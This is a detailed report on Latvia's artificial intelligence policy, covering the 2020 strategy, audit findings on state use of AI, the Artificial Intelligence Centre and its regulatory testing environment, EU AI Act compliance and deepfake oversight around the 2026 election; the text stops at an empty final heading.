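# Artificial intelligence policy in Latvia: the national strategy, the AI Centre and supervision under the EU AI Act

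## The 2020 strategy and the ministries in charge

The oldest part of Latvia's artificial intelligence policy is a government report from February 2020, which still serves as the national AI strategy. In March 2025 the Saeima, the Latvian parliament, passed a law creating an Artificial Intelligence Centre. As a member of the European Union, Latvia must also enforce the EU's AI Act. The Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development, known by its Latvian initials as VARAM, coordinates most of this work.

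The 2020 strategy is an informative report (*informatīvais ziņojums*). A ministry writes such a report and submits it to the Cabinet of Ministers, which takes note of it and can assign tasks to ministries in its meeting minutes. The tasks bind the ministries that receive them but create no duties for companies or citizens. The Saeima does not vote on them, and any funding still has to come through the budget. The official register lists the Cabinet of Ministers' *Par mākslīgā intelekta risinājumu attīstību* (2020), or "On the Development of Artificial Intelligence Solutions", as both an informative report and a policy planning document.

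The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has far more force because it applies directly in every member state. It bans a few uses, such as rating people by their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems in fields like hiring, education and policing. Some lower-risk systems are subject only to rules on transparency towards users, and most others face no special requirements. Each state must name authorities to check compliance, and fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Quo Vadis?*, a May 2025 presentation by Ozols, VARAM's deputy state secretary for digital transformation.

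### How the strategy came about

Latvia wrote its AI strategy at the prompting of the European Commission, which in December 2018 adopted a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence and invited member states to write national strategies by mid-2019. Prime Minister Krišjānis Kariņš's government put the task in its action plan, with a deadline of 31 July 2019. The Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* records that a draft went out for public consultation that month. The Cabinet took note of the final text on 4 February 2020, eleven months after Lithuania approved its strategy.

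The ministry, then called the Ministry of Environmental Protection and Regional Development, described *Par mākslīgā intelekta risinājumu attīstību* as the first document in Latvian public administration to deal with AI. Its stated purpose was to explain the technology and its risks, and to promote the use of AI in government and the wider economy. It planned action for about three years. The Commission sorted the proposed measures into six fields: education and skills, adoption in the public and private sectors, cooperation at home and abroad, law and ethics, data, and digital infrastructure.

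The strategy gave the most attention to government itself. AI Watch's *Latvia*, a summary by the Commission's monitoring service, describes an approach in which the Latvian public sector can lead by adopting AI solutions rather than developing new ones. In its announcement of the report, the Ministry of Environmental Protection and Regional Development (2020) pointed to tools already in use, including virtual assistants at the Enterprise Register and the State Revenue Service, the translation site hugo.lv, and speed cameras that recognise number plates. It credited the cameras with 43% fewer accidents and 87% fewer deaths on the roads where they stood. Those figures are weak evidence for AI, since drivers slow down for speed cameras whether or not the cameras use it.

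The ministry asked institutions to identify repetitive tasks in their work and sort them by how much a human still had to do. Software could sort incoming mail or make a first check of income declarations with almost no supervision. In medical diagnosis, or in drafting replies to citizens, it should only advise, and a person should decide. The ministry also wanted services that act before anyone applies. For example, parents of a child nearing school age would be offered a place at the nearest school and then a free public transport card. A more ambitious goal was for authorities to make and carry out decisions on the 2021–2027 EU regional funds within two working days of having all the information they needed, where technically and legally possible.

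### The tasks the Cabinet attached

*Mākslīgā intelekta ieviešana un izmantošana Latvijā* (2025), a review by the State Audit Office (Valsts kontrole), lists the Cabinet's decisions of 4 February 2020. The Cabinet made VARAM the lead institution for developing and introducing AI solutions in state administration. No ministry received an equivalent mandate for the private economy.

All ministries share the broadest task. Whenever they draft or amend a national or sectoral development plan, they must assess which state tasks they could automate and where they could use AI. VARAM advises them on this. They must also consider the related spending when they plan state budgets and EU funds for 2020–2029.

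The health sector responded to this duty with an annex to the Public Health Guidelines for 2021–2027. *Izvērtējums par automatizāciju un mākslīgā intelekta (MI) izmantošanu veselības nozarē* cites the Cabinet minutes as the reason it was written and lists dozens of possible uses of automation and AI, from a first computer reading of X-ray images to a virtual assistant for the museum of medical history. Many have little to do with AI. One suggested priority was to connect two databases, because the Health Inspectorate was publishing data on registered medical staff by hand, once a week, from several Excel and text files. Most entries describe what "could" happen, and none has a cost estimate. Still, when the auditors looked across government in 2025, they found reasonably concrete AI plans only in health and welfare.

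The Cabinet also took note that Latvian public investment in AI should reach 25 million euros a year by 2029. The financing chapter of the 2020 report and the auditors' list of Cabinet decisions both give that year, so 25 million is a level to reach by the end of the decade, not a yearly budget from 2020 onwards. The ministry derived the figure from the Commission's plan, without costing any projects. The plan foresaw investment of 20 billion euros a year across the EU by 2029, including 7 billion of public money. That is about 39 euros per inhabitant, of which 14 would be public. Multiplied by Latvia's population, this gives 74 million in total and 25 million from the state. *Latvia's National AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, instead gives an estimated budget of 35 million euros a year, which has no basis in the ministry's calculation.

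It is hard to establish how close Latvia has come to spending 25 million euros a year on AI. The ministry warned in 2020 that AI spending would often be inseparable from the cost of larger IT systems, and five years later Valsts kontrole found that institutions still had no common way to count it. The only sum on the auditors' list set aside for AI in public administration was 6.5 million euros of EU cohesion money for the whole 2021–2027 programme. Research grants and defence spending would add to this, but a programme of that size does not suggest that Latvia is on course to reach the annual figure.

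VARAM was responsible for the remaining tasks. By 30 December 2020 it was to add AI indicators to the e-index, a periodic assessment of digitalisation in state institutions and municipalities. The ministry hoped the indicators would draw institutions' attention to AI as well as measure their progress. Latvia has not carried out the e-index assessment since 2022.

By 1 June 2020 the ministry also had to send the Cabinet a second informative report, with recommendations on how public bodies should communicate about AI. The aim was more to present Latvia abroad as a modern and competitive country than to inform citizens. Ozols's selective 2025 timeline of Latvian AI policy lists no such report and has no entries between February 2020 and July 2021. The July 2021 entry is the Digital Transformation Guidelines, in which the Cabinet had told VARAM to make AI a priority of public administration.

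### Who does what

VARAM took its present name in 2024, when environmental protection moved to the Climate and Energy Ministry. It writes digital policy, advises other institutions on AI and coordinates the implementation of the AI Act. Its State Digital Development Agency works on shared digital services for government. Under the plans for the Artificial Intelligence Centre, the agency was to run the Centre's secretariat.

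The auditors considered three other ministries important: Economics, Education and Science, and Defence. Their statutes define no precise AI function, so each works on AI where it affects a field the ministry already runs. The Ministry of Economics covers business through its National Industrial Policy, which treats AI as a priority alongside the bioeconomy and information technology, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The Ministry of Education and Science is responsible for research and teaching, and funds part of the computing. The 2020 report anticipated that the defence sector would use AI to process intelligence data and support commanders' decisions, and would develop it closely with allies.

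This arrangement lets each ministry use its knowledge of its field. It also means that a ministry that does little about AI is neglecting a planning duty rather than a statutory one.

Some of the ministers in charge changed when Andris Kulbergs, who first became prime minister in late May 2026, formed a new government after the October election. The Saeima approved it on 17 November by 57 votes to 34, according to nra.lv's *Latvijā apstiprināta jauna valdība* (2026). Edgars Tavars, chairman of the Latvian Green Party, remains minister at VARAM. Nozare.lv's *Kulberga valdībā būs vairāki bezpartejiski ministri* (2026) lists Edgars Štelmahers as the new minister of economics and Česlavs Batņa as minister of education and science, with Raivis Melnis remaining at defence.

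VARAM may still grow. Kulbergs wants fewer ministries and intends to abolish the Climate and Energy Ministry first, according to Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs plans to appoint experts and abolish climate ministry* (2026). In late November, it was still undecided who would take over that ministry's work. In *Valsts vides dienests zem Ekonomikas ministrijas?*, a critical opinion piece, Simanovska (2026) complained that the government declaration had no clear plan for the transfer and mentioned rumours that environmental policy would return to VARAM. She was responding to Štelmahers, who had said he wanted the State Environmental Service for his own ministry. The dispute is about the environment, and VARAM has so far kept its responsibility for digital policy and AI.

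### The plans that took over

The 2020 report set a course for three years, ending in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, the ministry described every AI system then in use as narrow, meaning built for particular tasks, and said that many scientific and ethical problems remained to be solved before AI could become more general. The OECD found through a survey and interviews in 2024 that Latvian officials considered the strategy outdated and had never formally reviewed it, although the original plan was to evaluate it regularly.

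Latvia has instead relied on broader digital plans. The Digital Transformation Guidelines 2021–2027 came about six months later than the ministry had intended. The OECD credits them with keeping AI on the agenda, above all in language technology, health care and research. Valsts kontrole, however, could not identify specific AI measures in the guidelines or their implementation plan, and concluded that Latvia lacked an AI strategy with results, deadlines, responsible bodies and funding. The two assessments are compatible, because the guidelines include AI as a theme but provide no list of AI measures against which a minister could check progress.

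In January 2024 the government produced a roadmap for the EU's Digital Decade, a programme of common digital targets for 2030. The roadmap's chapter on AI has a budget of 165.09 million euros, the largest sum in any of these documents. The money is for the digitalisation of businesses in general, including cloud computing and big data, and the roadmap also does not give the share for AI separately. The total is therefore not a measure of AI spending and is not comparable with the 25 million target, which covers public investment specifically in AI.

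By May 2025 VARAM had a shorter list. Ozols presented five priorities:

- rules and practices that protect the rights of individuals and society
- innovation in AI and its path to the market, with the new Centre in charge
- AI skills
- the modernisation of state administration
- language technology that supports Latvian

Ozols planned to start a programme that same year to build a large language model for Latvian, the kind of system behind chatbots. This was a departure from the 2020 strategy, which had favoured adopting tools over developing them. That approach works as long as others make tools that handle Latvian well, but Latvia has fewer than two million people, and the government evidently did not want to depend on others to do so.

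### Computing power

Ozols said that Latvia did not have enough computing power, which is needed to build models. The AI Factory Antenna, a project that runs from 2026 to 2028, is meant to address this shortage. AI factories are EU-backed centres that combine a supercomputer with expert support for its users, and an antenna connects another country to one of them. Latvia was among 13 member states that won support for an antenna in October 2025, and it will connect to the LUMI AI Factory in Finland, according to the Ministry of Education and Science's *Latvia Joins the European Artificial Intelligence Factories Network* (2025).

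The budget is 8.4 million euros, of which 3.98 million is national co-funding from that ministry. Riga Technical University leads the work, and its partners include the University of Latvia, the State Digital Development Agency and the Artificial Intelligence Centre. Raimonds Čudars, then the minister at VARAM, promised the public sector "several million AI training hours" through the agency and the Centre. These hours are probably the most concrete help any of these plans offers a state institution that wants to train a model on its own data, provided it has staff who can use them.

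A far larger project is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 five European technology companies included Latvia in their development plan for an AI gigafactory, a set of very large computing centres in several countries that would operate as a single system for companies, researchers and public bodies across Europe. nra.lv's *Latvijas MI projekts var atvērt jaunas iespējas Latvijas tehnoloģiju un inženierijas uzņēmumiem* (2026) reports that the Investment and Development Agency of Latvia has coordinated the country's part since 2025, working with international investors and state institutions. The agency expects investment and orders for Latvian firms, but its job is to attract investors, so its optimism does not indicate whether the companies will build the centres.

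### Whether a new strategy exists

Ozols aimed to start revising the AI strategy in 2025. The entry for *Latvia's National AI Strategy*, which an OECD analyst last updated on 17 May 2026, still named the 2020 report, listed an evaluation as planned but not yet done, and used the responsible ministry's old name. As of early December 2026, Latvia has no known successor strategy, either adopted or published in draft.

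## How public administration uses AI

Latvian state institutions use AI mostly to translate documents, summarise and draft texts, and answer routine questions. They use both shared tools that the state paid to develop and commercial chatbots that institutions or individual officials have adopted on their own. The review that Valsts kontrole published on 6 May 2025 is the fullest account of both.

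### Translation, speech and virtual assistants

Hugo.lv is the state's shared language platform. The Culture Information Systems Centre, a state body, developed it with the Latvian language technology company Tilde, using state and EU money. Officials and residents can use it to translate documents and websites between Latvian, English and Russian, and to process speech. Valsts kontrole describes the platform's protection of personal data as strong, which matters because officials may otherwise paste citizens' letters into a commercial website.

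The same work later produced a virtual assistant that answers questions about public services. It connects to the common platform for state and municipal websites, so an institution can add it without building its own. Some institutions also have assistants adapted to their work, which advise employees on internal procedures or help handle customers' calls.

Speech recognition takes more preparation because systems learn from large collections of speech and text, and small languages have fewer of these. One project created a specialised collection of media content to train hugo.lv's speech recognition, which should allow the Digital Library to subtitle and index audiovisual recordings. Another assembled modern texts in Latgalian, the written language of eastern Latvia. The auditors called several of the language projects successful but gave no figures for the tools' accuracy or number of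 users.

In health and welfare, the auditors mostly found plans. The 2023 Digital Health Strategy treats AI as one possible way to analyse health data and provides for guidelines on its safe use in medical institutions. The welfare guidelines for 2021–2027 support using AI in social services and to match job seekers with vacancies. Survey respondents reported using AI in fields including health, justice, education, agriculture and finance. The auditors kept the answers anonymous, so the survey does not show which AI tools, if any, the courts use.

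### How many institutions use AI

The State Audit Office of Latvia (Valsts kontrole) invited 119 state institutions, but no municipalities, to answer its survey on AI. Of these, 83 replied. Six sent more than one response, so the main percentages are based on 93 responses. The review was part of a joint project with audit offices in ten other countries and was meant to collect facts quickly. The auditors made no formal recommendations, but they were fairly open about what they thought was missing. The English summary, *Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence in Latvia* (2025), gives the main percentages but omits the annex with the full survey results.

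Sixteen respondents (17%) said their institution actively used AI, 20 (22%) had plans to use it soon, and 51 (55%) had no clear plan. Another said its staff had used ChatGPT for a few months but stopped when the licence ran out.

VARAM's 2024 survey had found far more use of AI. Of the 84 participating institutions, 49% said they used AI in their services or processes, most often in customer service. The auditors attributed the gap of 32 percentage points to the lack of a common definition of AI. The wording probably mattered as well, because an institution with a virtual assistant on its website could say yes to VARAM's question without regarding itself as an active user of AI.

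The 17% figure also leaves out some informal use. Among the 51 respondents without a clear plan, one said it was already using ChatGPT, another used AI to analyse data and draft explanatory notes, and a third had installed a tool with AI elements that removes personal details from documents. The 17% is therefore better read as a measure of organised use. It is also old. Respondents' comments suggest they completed the survey in late 2024, and the auditors expected use to grow quickly.

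### What institutions get out of it

The annex counts 17 respondents as having experience with AI, including the 16 active users and the one that had stopped using it. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot made up 43% of the tools they selected, and adapted virtual assistants made up 29%. Officials used them to write minutes, prepare procurement specifications, find errors in database queries and generate program code. One institution was testing a more specialised system that identifies names and other key items in reports.

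Seven of the 17 institutions said that productivity had risen, and eight had yet to assess it. The seven mostly mentioned saved time. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because they judged their own work and had no common method of measurement.

Eight of the 17 institutions had spent up to 10,000 euros on introducing AI, and only one had spent between 100,000 and 250,000. Seven had not recorded the cost. Some institutions used free versions of AI tools, and one paid for licences out of savings because its budget had no money for them.

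Across all 93 responses, the most common obstacles were money and security. About three quarters of respondents agreed, fully or partly, that each was an obstacle, while only 13% saw the head of their institution as one. One respondent said that if an institution pays for a pilot project and then decides not to adopt the tool, officials may face disciplinary action for wasting public money. Training would not remove such a risk, which makes it safer for an official to try nothing or to use a free chatbot that needs no procurement.

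VARAM counted 13,588 state employees trained in AI in 2024, but the true number is probably lower. The figure adds up the participants in six listed courses, so anyone who took two courses may be counted twice. In the auditors' survey, a third of respondents said their institution had organised no central training.

### Guidelines and risk checks

When the auditors asked, 6% of respondents had guidelines for their employees on using AI, and another 25% intended to write them. Similarly, 12% had assessed the risks of AI, 48% planned to, and 40% had no such plans. This means that 94% had no guidelines and 88% had no risk assessment. Two of the review's best-known findings, that 69% had no guidelines and 40% had no risk management covering AI, give lower figures because they leave out institutions that only planned to act.

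Many of these institutions were not officially using AI, which makes the gap less alarming. But of the 17 institutions with AI already in place, nine had not checked their tools for bias or other ethical risks, and eight had no specific security requirements for them. All 17 reported no incidents, such as cyberattacks or attempts to manipulate a system, but with so few checks, some problems could have gone unnoticed.

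Eleven of the 17 respondents said they used no external cloud service to train or operate AI, but the most common tools in the group were chatbots that normally run on their providers' servers. Some respondents may have been thinking only of systems made for their institution. If so, they may also have overlooked chatbots when they answered the question about personal data.

Several respondents asked for one set of guidelines for the whole administration, which did not exist in May 2025. Cert.lv, the national cybersecurity incident response body, had published advice on using AI tools safely, and at least one institution followed it. The Artificial Intelligence Centre is responsible by law for writing guidelines for the public and private sectors.

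As early as 2019, the draft Cabinet decision on the AI report included a task for the Ministry of Justice to examine whether the spread of AI required changes in the law. The ministry objected that this was VARAM's responsibility and suggested that VARAM write guidelines on applying existing law to AI. The drafters deleted the task without reassigning it. According to Valsts kontrole, no further work followed until the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

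### The tasks of 2020, five years on

In a sample of development plans, the auditors found that ministries had not always considered automation and AI, although the Cabinet required them to. VARAM had not tracked which ministries had done so. The government has set a target for 75% of small and medium-sized enterprises to use at least one AI technology by 2030, but it has no equivalent numerical target for its own institutions.

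AI spending is just as hard to track. When the OECD asked what Latvia invested in AI, VARAM compiled a list of completed and planned projects worth 1.2 billion euros. About 1.1 billion was the entire planned funding of the Digital Transformation Guidelines, which the ministry described as technologically neutral. The list also included a data-sharing platform whose purpose was not directly related to AI. The auditors could not determine how much of the total was for AI.

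Nobody can calculate how much institutions have spent on AI, because budget law does not require them to record that spending separately. The 165.09 million euros for digitalising businesses does not measure it. Neither does the 6.5 million euros of EU cohesion money, which is an allocation under one programme and excludes chatbot subscriptions that institutions pay for from their ordinary budgets.

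VARAM never added the required AI indicators to the e-index. It explained that it now relies on assessments by the OECD and the European Commission instead of the e-index. The auditors replied that those assessments cover whole countries, while the e-index could show which institutions were falling behind.

International rankings place Latvia below Estonia and Lithuania. In the Government AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights, Latvia fell from 37th of 160 countries in 2021 to 48th of 188 in 2024. The growing number of countries explains part of the fall, but Latvia's total score also slipped slightly. Valsts kontrole took such results as an indirect sign that AI in Latvian public administration might be less successful than in the other Baltic states. The components of the index, each scored out of 100, give a more mixed picture:

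| Country | Rank, 2021 → 2024 | Government | Technology sector | Data and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 37 → 48 | 68.74 → 74.46 | 41.45 → 35.72 | 76.60 → 75.43 |
| Lithuania | 30 → 33 | 72.79 → 77.63 | 44.27 → 43.02 | 78.50 → 82.75 |
| Estonia | 21 → 21 | 77.65 → 86.71 | 49.46 → 48.97 | 80.45 → 82.19 |

Latvia's government score rose and moved slightly closer to Lithuania's, but Latvia lost ground to Lithuania in the technology sector and in data and infrastructure. Estonia pulled ahead on all three components. The ranking is therefore a reason to worry about companies and data at least as much as about the work of ministries.

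### The ministry's reply

In its opinion annexed to the review, VARAM mainly disputed the finding that Latvia has no AI strategy. The ministry argued that the 2020 report had suited its time, when few organisations used AI. It also pointed to a February 2025 informative report on carrying out the AI Act, which lists the responsible institutions, deadlines and the resources they need. In the ministry's view, this report replaces a strategy in the short term. VARAM nevertheless called a single AI strategy one of its next priorities.

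The February 2025 report contains much of what the auditors found missing from the 2020 report, but it is about how Latvia will supervise AI and comply with EU law. It is a weak substitute for a plan that sets out which services a ministry should improve with AI and how to measure the result.

The ministry (VARAM) did accept the criticism that Latvia had no data strategy, and expected to finish one in 2025. An AI system that serves several institutions usually needs data from all of them, and the auditors had found that institutions often did not know what data others held.

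### The Data Governance Strategy

The resulting draft, *Datu pārvaldības stratēģijas 2026*, covers 2026–2030 and has five strands, one of them on data analysis and AI. In it, VARAM acknowledges that institutions do not fully know what information they hold, that they describe it in different ways, and that only a few, such as the State Revenue Service, have units that manage data.

The strand on AI relies on a secure data-processing environment. The Central Statistical Bureau would combine data from different state registers there, and institutions could analyse the data or develop and test AI systems under controlled conditions. Where possible, developers would start with synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones without describing real people. The state's data-sharing platform can already generate such records, but they are not linked to each other. VARAM wants to link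 them across institutions so that developers can test systems that draw on several registers.

The secure environment has a budget of 3.4 million euros, of which 2.89 million would come from the European Regional Development Fund. The targets are no AI projects there in 2026 or 2027, one in 2028, two in 2029 and three in 2030. The first would come in the final year of the AI Factory Antenna. VARAM also expects the strategy to save about 21 million euros by 2030, but it bases this estimate on cheaper data exchange and changes to open data, not on AI.

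The strategy has met resistance within government. The Ministry of Transport opposed the planned National Data Council, data laboratory and data stewards in its formal opinion on the draft, *Atzinumi 26-TA-347*, arguing that existing bodies already did this work. The Latvian Association of Local and Regional Governments withheld agreement on 7 July in its *Atzinumi 26-TA-347* (2026) because the draft gave contradictory deadlines for connecting municipalities to the data-sharing platform. The Ministry of Education and Science asked in its *Atzinumi 26-TA-347* how any tasks not covered by the state budget would be funded.

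*Datu pārvaldības stratēģija 2026-2030.gadam*, a presentation by Ozols, Bisenieks and Krakops on Latvia's data management strategy for 2026-2030, gives August 2026 as the planned approval date. The draft order to approve the strategy, the Cabinet of Ministers' *Par Datu pārvaldības stratēģiju 2026* (2026), was still unsigned on 29 July, and it is unclear whether the Cabinet has adopted it since. Under the order, EU funds would pay for the work until 2029. After that, if the state budget provides too little, institutions would carry out only the measures they can afford.

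## The Artificial Intelligence Centre

The Artificial Intelligence Centre is a foundation that ministries, universities and the technology industry set up in 2025 to promote AI in Latvia. It can exempt developers from some legal requirements for a limited time so that they can test AI systems. Since June 2026 it has also had to give opinions on the use of AI and deepfakes in election campaigns. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos of things that never happened.

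### How the law took shape

The Cabinet approved the bill on 3 December 2024, as VARAM announced, and the Saeima received it on 21 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on the development of artificial intelligence*. The Cabinet's original text, *Mākslīgā intelekta attīstības likums*, provided for a much weaker Centre that would have built partnerships, raised money, written guidelines and organised data sets for training AI. It would have had no power to relax rules, no role in elections and no right to use personal data.

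By early February, President Edgars Rinkēvičs had sent the Saeima's Public Administration Committee a proposal to add a "regulatory sandbox" to the plans for the Centre, in which companies could develop and test AI systems without meeting every normal requirement. He argued that this would make testing faster and less risky, according to The Baltic Times' *President proposes 'regulatory sandbox' for Latvian National AI Center* (2025).

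The Saeima adopted the law on 6 March, about six weeks after receiving the bill. The law included the sandbox under the name "special regulatory environment" and added the election task. It also gave the Centre the right to request personal data from state information systems, which reversed the government's original position.

### A foundation with state tasks

Under the Saeima's *Artificial Intelligence Centre Law*, the Centre belongs in the ordinary register of associations and foundations, and its staff are not public officials. But the state has delegated some of its tasks to the Centre, and VARAM supervises how it carries out those tasks. The Centre can also issue administrative acts, which are binding decisions that public authorities normally make.

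A nine-member supervisory board oversees the Centre. VARAM and the ministries of economics and defence have one seat each, and the private sector and higher education nominate the other six members, so the state holds a minority of the seats. The board appoints and dismisses the director, who runs the Centre alone. The State Digital Development Agency acts as the secretariat and provides IT, legal support, procurement, record-keeping and information security.

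Board members are unpaid, which LMT's *Artificial Intelligence Center opens in Latvia* (2025) presents as a guarantee of their objectivity and independence. LMT is a telecommunications company with a seat on the board. Its argument is weak because an unpaid member can still have a commercial interest in what the Centre decides.

The Centre may receive money from the state budget, foreign aid projects, donations and non-profit economic activity. People and companies in Latvia or abroad may donate, and state-owned companies may also give money or property. The law requires the Centre to be open about how it obtains and uses these resources, but does not stop a donor from applying to test its own product in the special regulatory environment.

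Under Section 4 of the law, the Centre must find and coordinate AI projects, identify security risks, improve skills, write guidelines and propose policy. It must also promote the Latvian language in AI products and organise data sets for training. The Centre has a broad mandate but planned to employ only four people.

### How the special regulatory environment works

The Cabinet had until 31 May 2025 to issue the detailed rules but adopted them more than seven months late, on 13 January 2026. They are set out in Regulation No. 12, the Cabinet of Ministers' *Kārtība, kādā Mākslīgā intelekta centrs organizē speciālo regulatīvo vidi un datu apstrādi* (2026), which took effect three days after adoption. Ministries had argued over the draft for months. The Cabinet of Ministers' *Izziņa 25-TA-781* (2025), a table of their objections from mid-December, includes near-final wording for many of the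 regulation's provisions.

Developers can apply when the Centre opens a call, which must last at least 30 days. Under VARAM's selection rules, *Speciālās regulatīvās vides mākslīgā intelekta sistēmu attīstībai projektu iesniegumu atlases nolikums*, applicants must be organisations registered in Latvia, elsewhere in the European Economic Area or in Switzerland. The AI system must be new or about to change substantially, and it must not involve a practice that the AI Act bans.

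The law excludes companies under sanctions and those that have faced criminal penalties in the past five years. It also excludes companies under the decisive influence of Russia or Belarus, their citizens, or firms registered there. The wording makes no exception for citizens of those countries who live in Latvia, so a Riga start-up whose majority owner is a Russian citizen could not take part.

The Centre checks these conditions and forwards the application within three working days to the competent institutions, which are the bodies responsible for the project's field or for the data it needs. These may include a municipality where the developer wants to test the system. The institutions have ten working days to reply, or three weeks if the project concerns defence.

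The Ministry of Defence considered ten days too short for large projects and suggested that the Centre learn to assess applications itself, with help from outside experts. The other institutions also needed to build their knowledge of AI. The explanatory note to the regulation suggested that they review their job grades to attract qualified staff, or pay for outside experts in special cases.

A commission that the director appoints then scores each application out of 100:

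| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Technical readiness and the applicant's own computing resources | 30 |
| Need for a special legal regime | 25 |
| Innovation | 20 |
| Contribution to government development and digital plans | 15 |
| High-risk status under the AI Act | 10 |

The scoring favours mature products. A system that already works in practice can earn all 30 readiness points, while a laboratory prototype would normally get 12. This makes a quick pilot more likely to succeed but offers less to a young company that needs help with development. The need for exemptions, the main reason to have such an environment, counts for only a quarter of the total.

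The Centre admits at most three systems per call and must announce its decision within 45 days of the closing date. Unsuccessful applicants have one month to appeal to the Administrative District Court.

For each project it accepts, the Centre issues an administrative act setting out which legal requirements the developer may disregard, for how long and on what conditions. Each exemption must be objectively necessary, and the testing must not endanger public security, the environment, the economy or people's health and lives. The Centre must also take the institutions' recommendations and objections into account.

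The law does not limit which statutes the Centre can set aside. When the Ministry of the Interior asked for an explanation, VARAM gave an example unrelated to AI. Before the army could accept a Latvian-built Patria armoured vehicle, the vehicle had to complete at least 200 kilometres on public roads. Only registered vehicles could use those roads, and the authorities could not register a vehicle until it had passed its tests. The Saeima had to amend the Road Traffic Law, whereas a special regulatory environment would have needed only an exemption.

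As the example shows, this power is useful, but it is also broad because it lets a foundation suspend requirements that parliament imposed. The Ministry of the Interior warned that the ban on endangering people could have no practical effect unless the regulation explained how the Centre would enforce it. VARAM marked the objection as accepted, but the text it added covered only requests for data.

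### Personal data from state registers

If a project needs personal data from a state register, the Centre must specify the legal basis, purpose and amount when it requests the data. An earlier draft would have required institutions to hand over data without checking whether the request was lawful. The Data State Inspectorate (DVI), the data protection authority, objected that institutions remain responsible for what they release, and VARAM removed the provision. If an institution refuses a request, the Centre can report the refusal to the State Chancellery. The DVI can restrict or suspend the use of the data if it suspects a violation.

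The developer works with the data on a platform at the Central Statistical Bureau, which charges for preparing data sets. Only people who are directly involved in the project and have signed a data agreement have access. According to the explanatory note, the environment cannot use state secrets or restricted-access information, which significantly limits a right to data that looks very broad in the law.

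After the test period, the Bureau must delete the data immediately if possible, and otherwise within six months. The Ministry of the Interior found a weakness in this rule. According to the explanatory note, the possibility that an AI model will retain some of its training data cannot be ruled out completely. The rule covers the files on the Bureau's platform but not any traces of the data left in the finished model.

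### The first three pilots

The Centre had completed its first selection by 3 August 2026, when director Guna Puce discussed the results with Rinkēvičs. According to the President's office (Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, 2026), one pilot tailors support to a child's development, another helps people with diabetes look after their health, and the third automates processes within organisations. The office did not name the developers or mention any rules that the Centre had suspended for them.

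The diabetes pilot could become the most demanding test of the system. A tool that only helps patients track their own measurements may need little more than advice on the rules for medical products. But training it on state health records would require a formal data request, the DVI's opinion and the Bureau's platform. The draft Data Governance Strategy forecast no AI project in the Bureau's secure environment before 2028. If the pilot depends on that environment, it may have to start with data from other sources.

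No results from the pilots are known as of early December 2026. In August, Rinkēvičs asked for the environment to grow from support for individual projects into a widely used platform. That growth will be slow unless the Centre changes its selection rules, because each call is limited to three systems and even the shortest call can take up to 75 days, including the decision.

### Why it is not the sandbox that the AI Act requires

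Latvia's special regulatory environment does not fulfil the country's duty to establish a sandbox under the EU AI Act. Chapter VI of the Act requires each member state to ensure that its competent authorities establish at least one. These are the authorities that a state designates to supervise AI systems or to approve the bodies that certify them. The government's February 2025 list of these authorities does not include the Centre.

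In its formal opinion of 22 October, *Atzinumi 25-TA-781* (2025), the Ministry of Justice (Tieslietu ministrija) asked VARAM to explain how the environment served the purpose of the Centre's law and how Latvia would otherwise comply with the AI Act. VARAM added to the explanatory note that the Centre's environment was not a sandbox under Article 57(1) of the Act, and promised to meet the EU requirement through another legal act once the European Commission had published its implementing rules. The Ministry of Economics then questioned whether the regulation was worth continuing at all.

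In a sandbox under the EU AI Act, developers who follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act. *Article 59* also allows developers to reuse personal data to build certain systems in the public interest, but only in such a sandbox. Developers in the Centre's environment have neither advantage. The Centre can exempt them from Latvian rules, but a Latvian law cannot exempt anyone from an EU regulation. For access to personal data, the environment relies on the Latvian law, which the DVI accepted as a legal basis.

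This weakens one of the environment's main attractions. The selection rules give extra points to high-risk systems because their developers face the hardest compliance questions. Many of those questions come from the AI Act, and the Centre can advise developers on the Act but cannot exempt them from it.

The original Article 57 of the AI Act, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VI*, required each national sandbox to be operational by 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a later date may now apply. Latvia has no known sandbox that meets the requirement. It could set one up through a designated authority, create one jointly with other member states or join an existing one that offers equivalent coverage. The Centre's procedures and experience would be useful in any of these cases.

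### Deepfakes and the 2026 election

Since 1 June 2026 the Centre has had to give opinions on cases involving AI or deepfakes during election campaigns, on election day, and when the Saeima elects, appoints or approves public officials. The law does not specify who may ask for an opinion or how quickly the Centre must respond. It also does not let the Centre remove a video or fine the person behind it. An opinion can help only if it arrives before the fake causes harm and the media, the police or another authority acts on it.

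The new duty began four months before the Saeima election of 3 October. Rinkēvičs had asked the Centre in March to develop a procedure for detecting AI-generated content accurately and in time. In August Puce said on television that people could not tell by eye whether something, especially a text, was real, according to LA.LV's *Kā cilvēks var saprast* (2026).

The Centre's best-documented work for the election is a voter guide, also published in Latgalian as *MI i vieliešonys* (Latvijas Mākslīgā intelekta centrs, 2026). It explains how AI can influence elections, what rules apply in Latvia and what to do about misleading content. Its examples include chatbots that pose as party supporters in online comments and AI tools that invent a candidate's diploma or voting record. It warns especially about fake audio, which is relatively easy to make.

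According to the guide, voters are their own best protection against disinformation. This fits poorly with Puce's warning unless voters take it as advice to check where a recording came from rather than to look for flaws in it.

It is unclear whether the Centre issued any opinions during the campaign, and there is no good evidence of its effect on voters. The campaign may have produced few serious cases. Daily Baltic's *Latvian security service says election provocations remain possible* (2026) reported that in late September the State Security Service had found no significant, systematic attempt by Russia or another hostile state to help a particular party or candidate. The service had still detected no broad, organised influence campaign by election day, according to Daily Baltic's *False claims about voting may target Latvian voters on election day* (2026). These findings concern organised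 interference, so they do not rule out individual deepfakes, and they are not evidence that the Centre prevented interference.

Rinkēvičs returned to the subject after the election. At an online meeting of leaders on AI safety on 28 October, he stressed AI's risks to the information space and democracy, according to Valsts prezidenta kanceleja's *Valsts prezidents uzsver mākslīgā intelekta iespējamos riskus informatīvajai telpai un demokrātijai* (2026).

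### The dispute over the slow start

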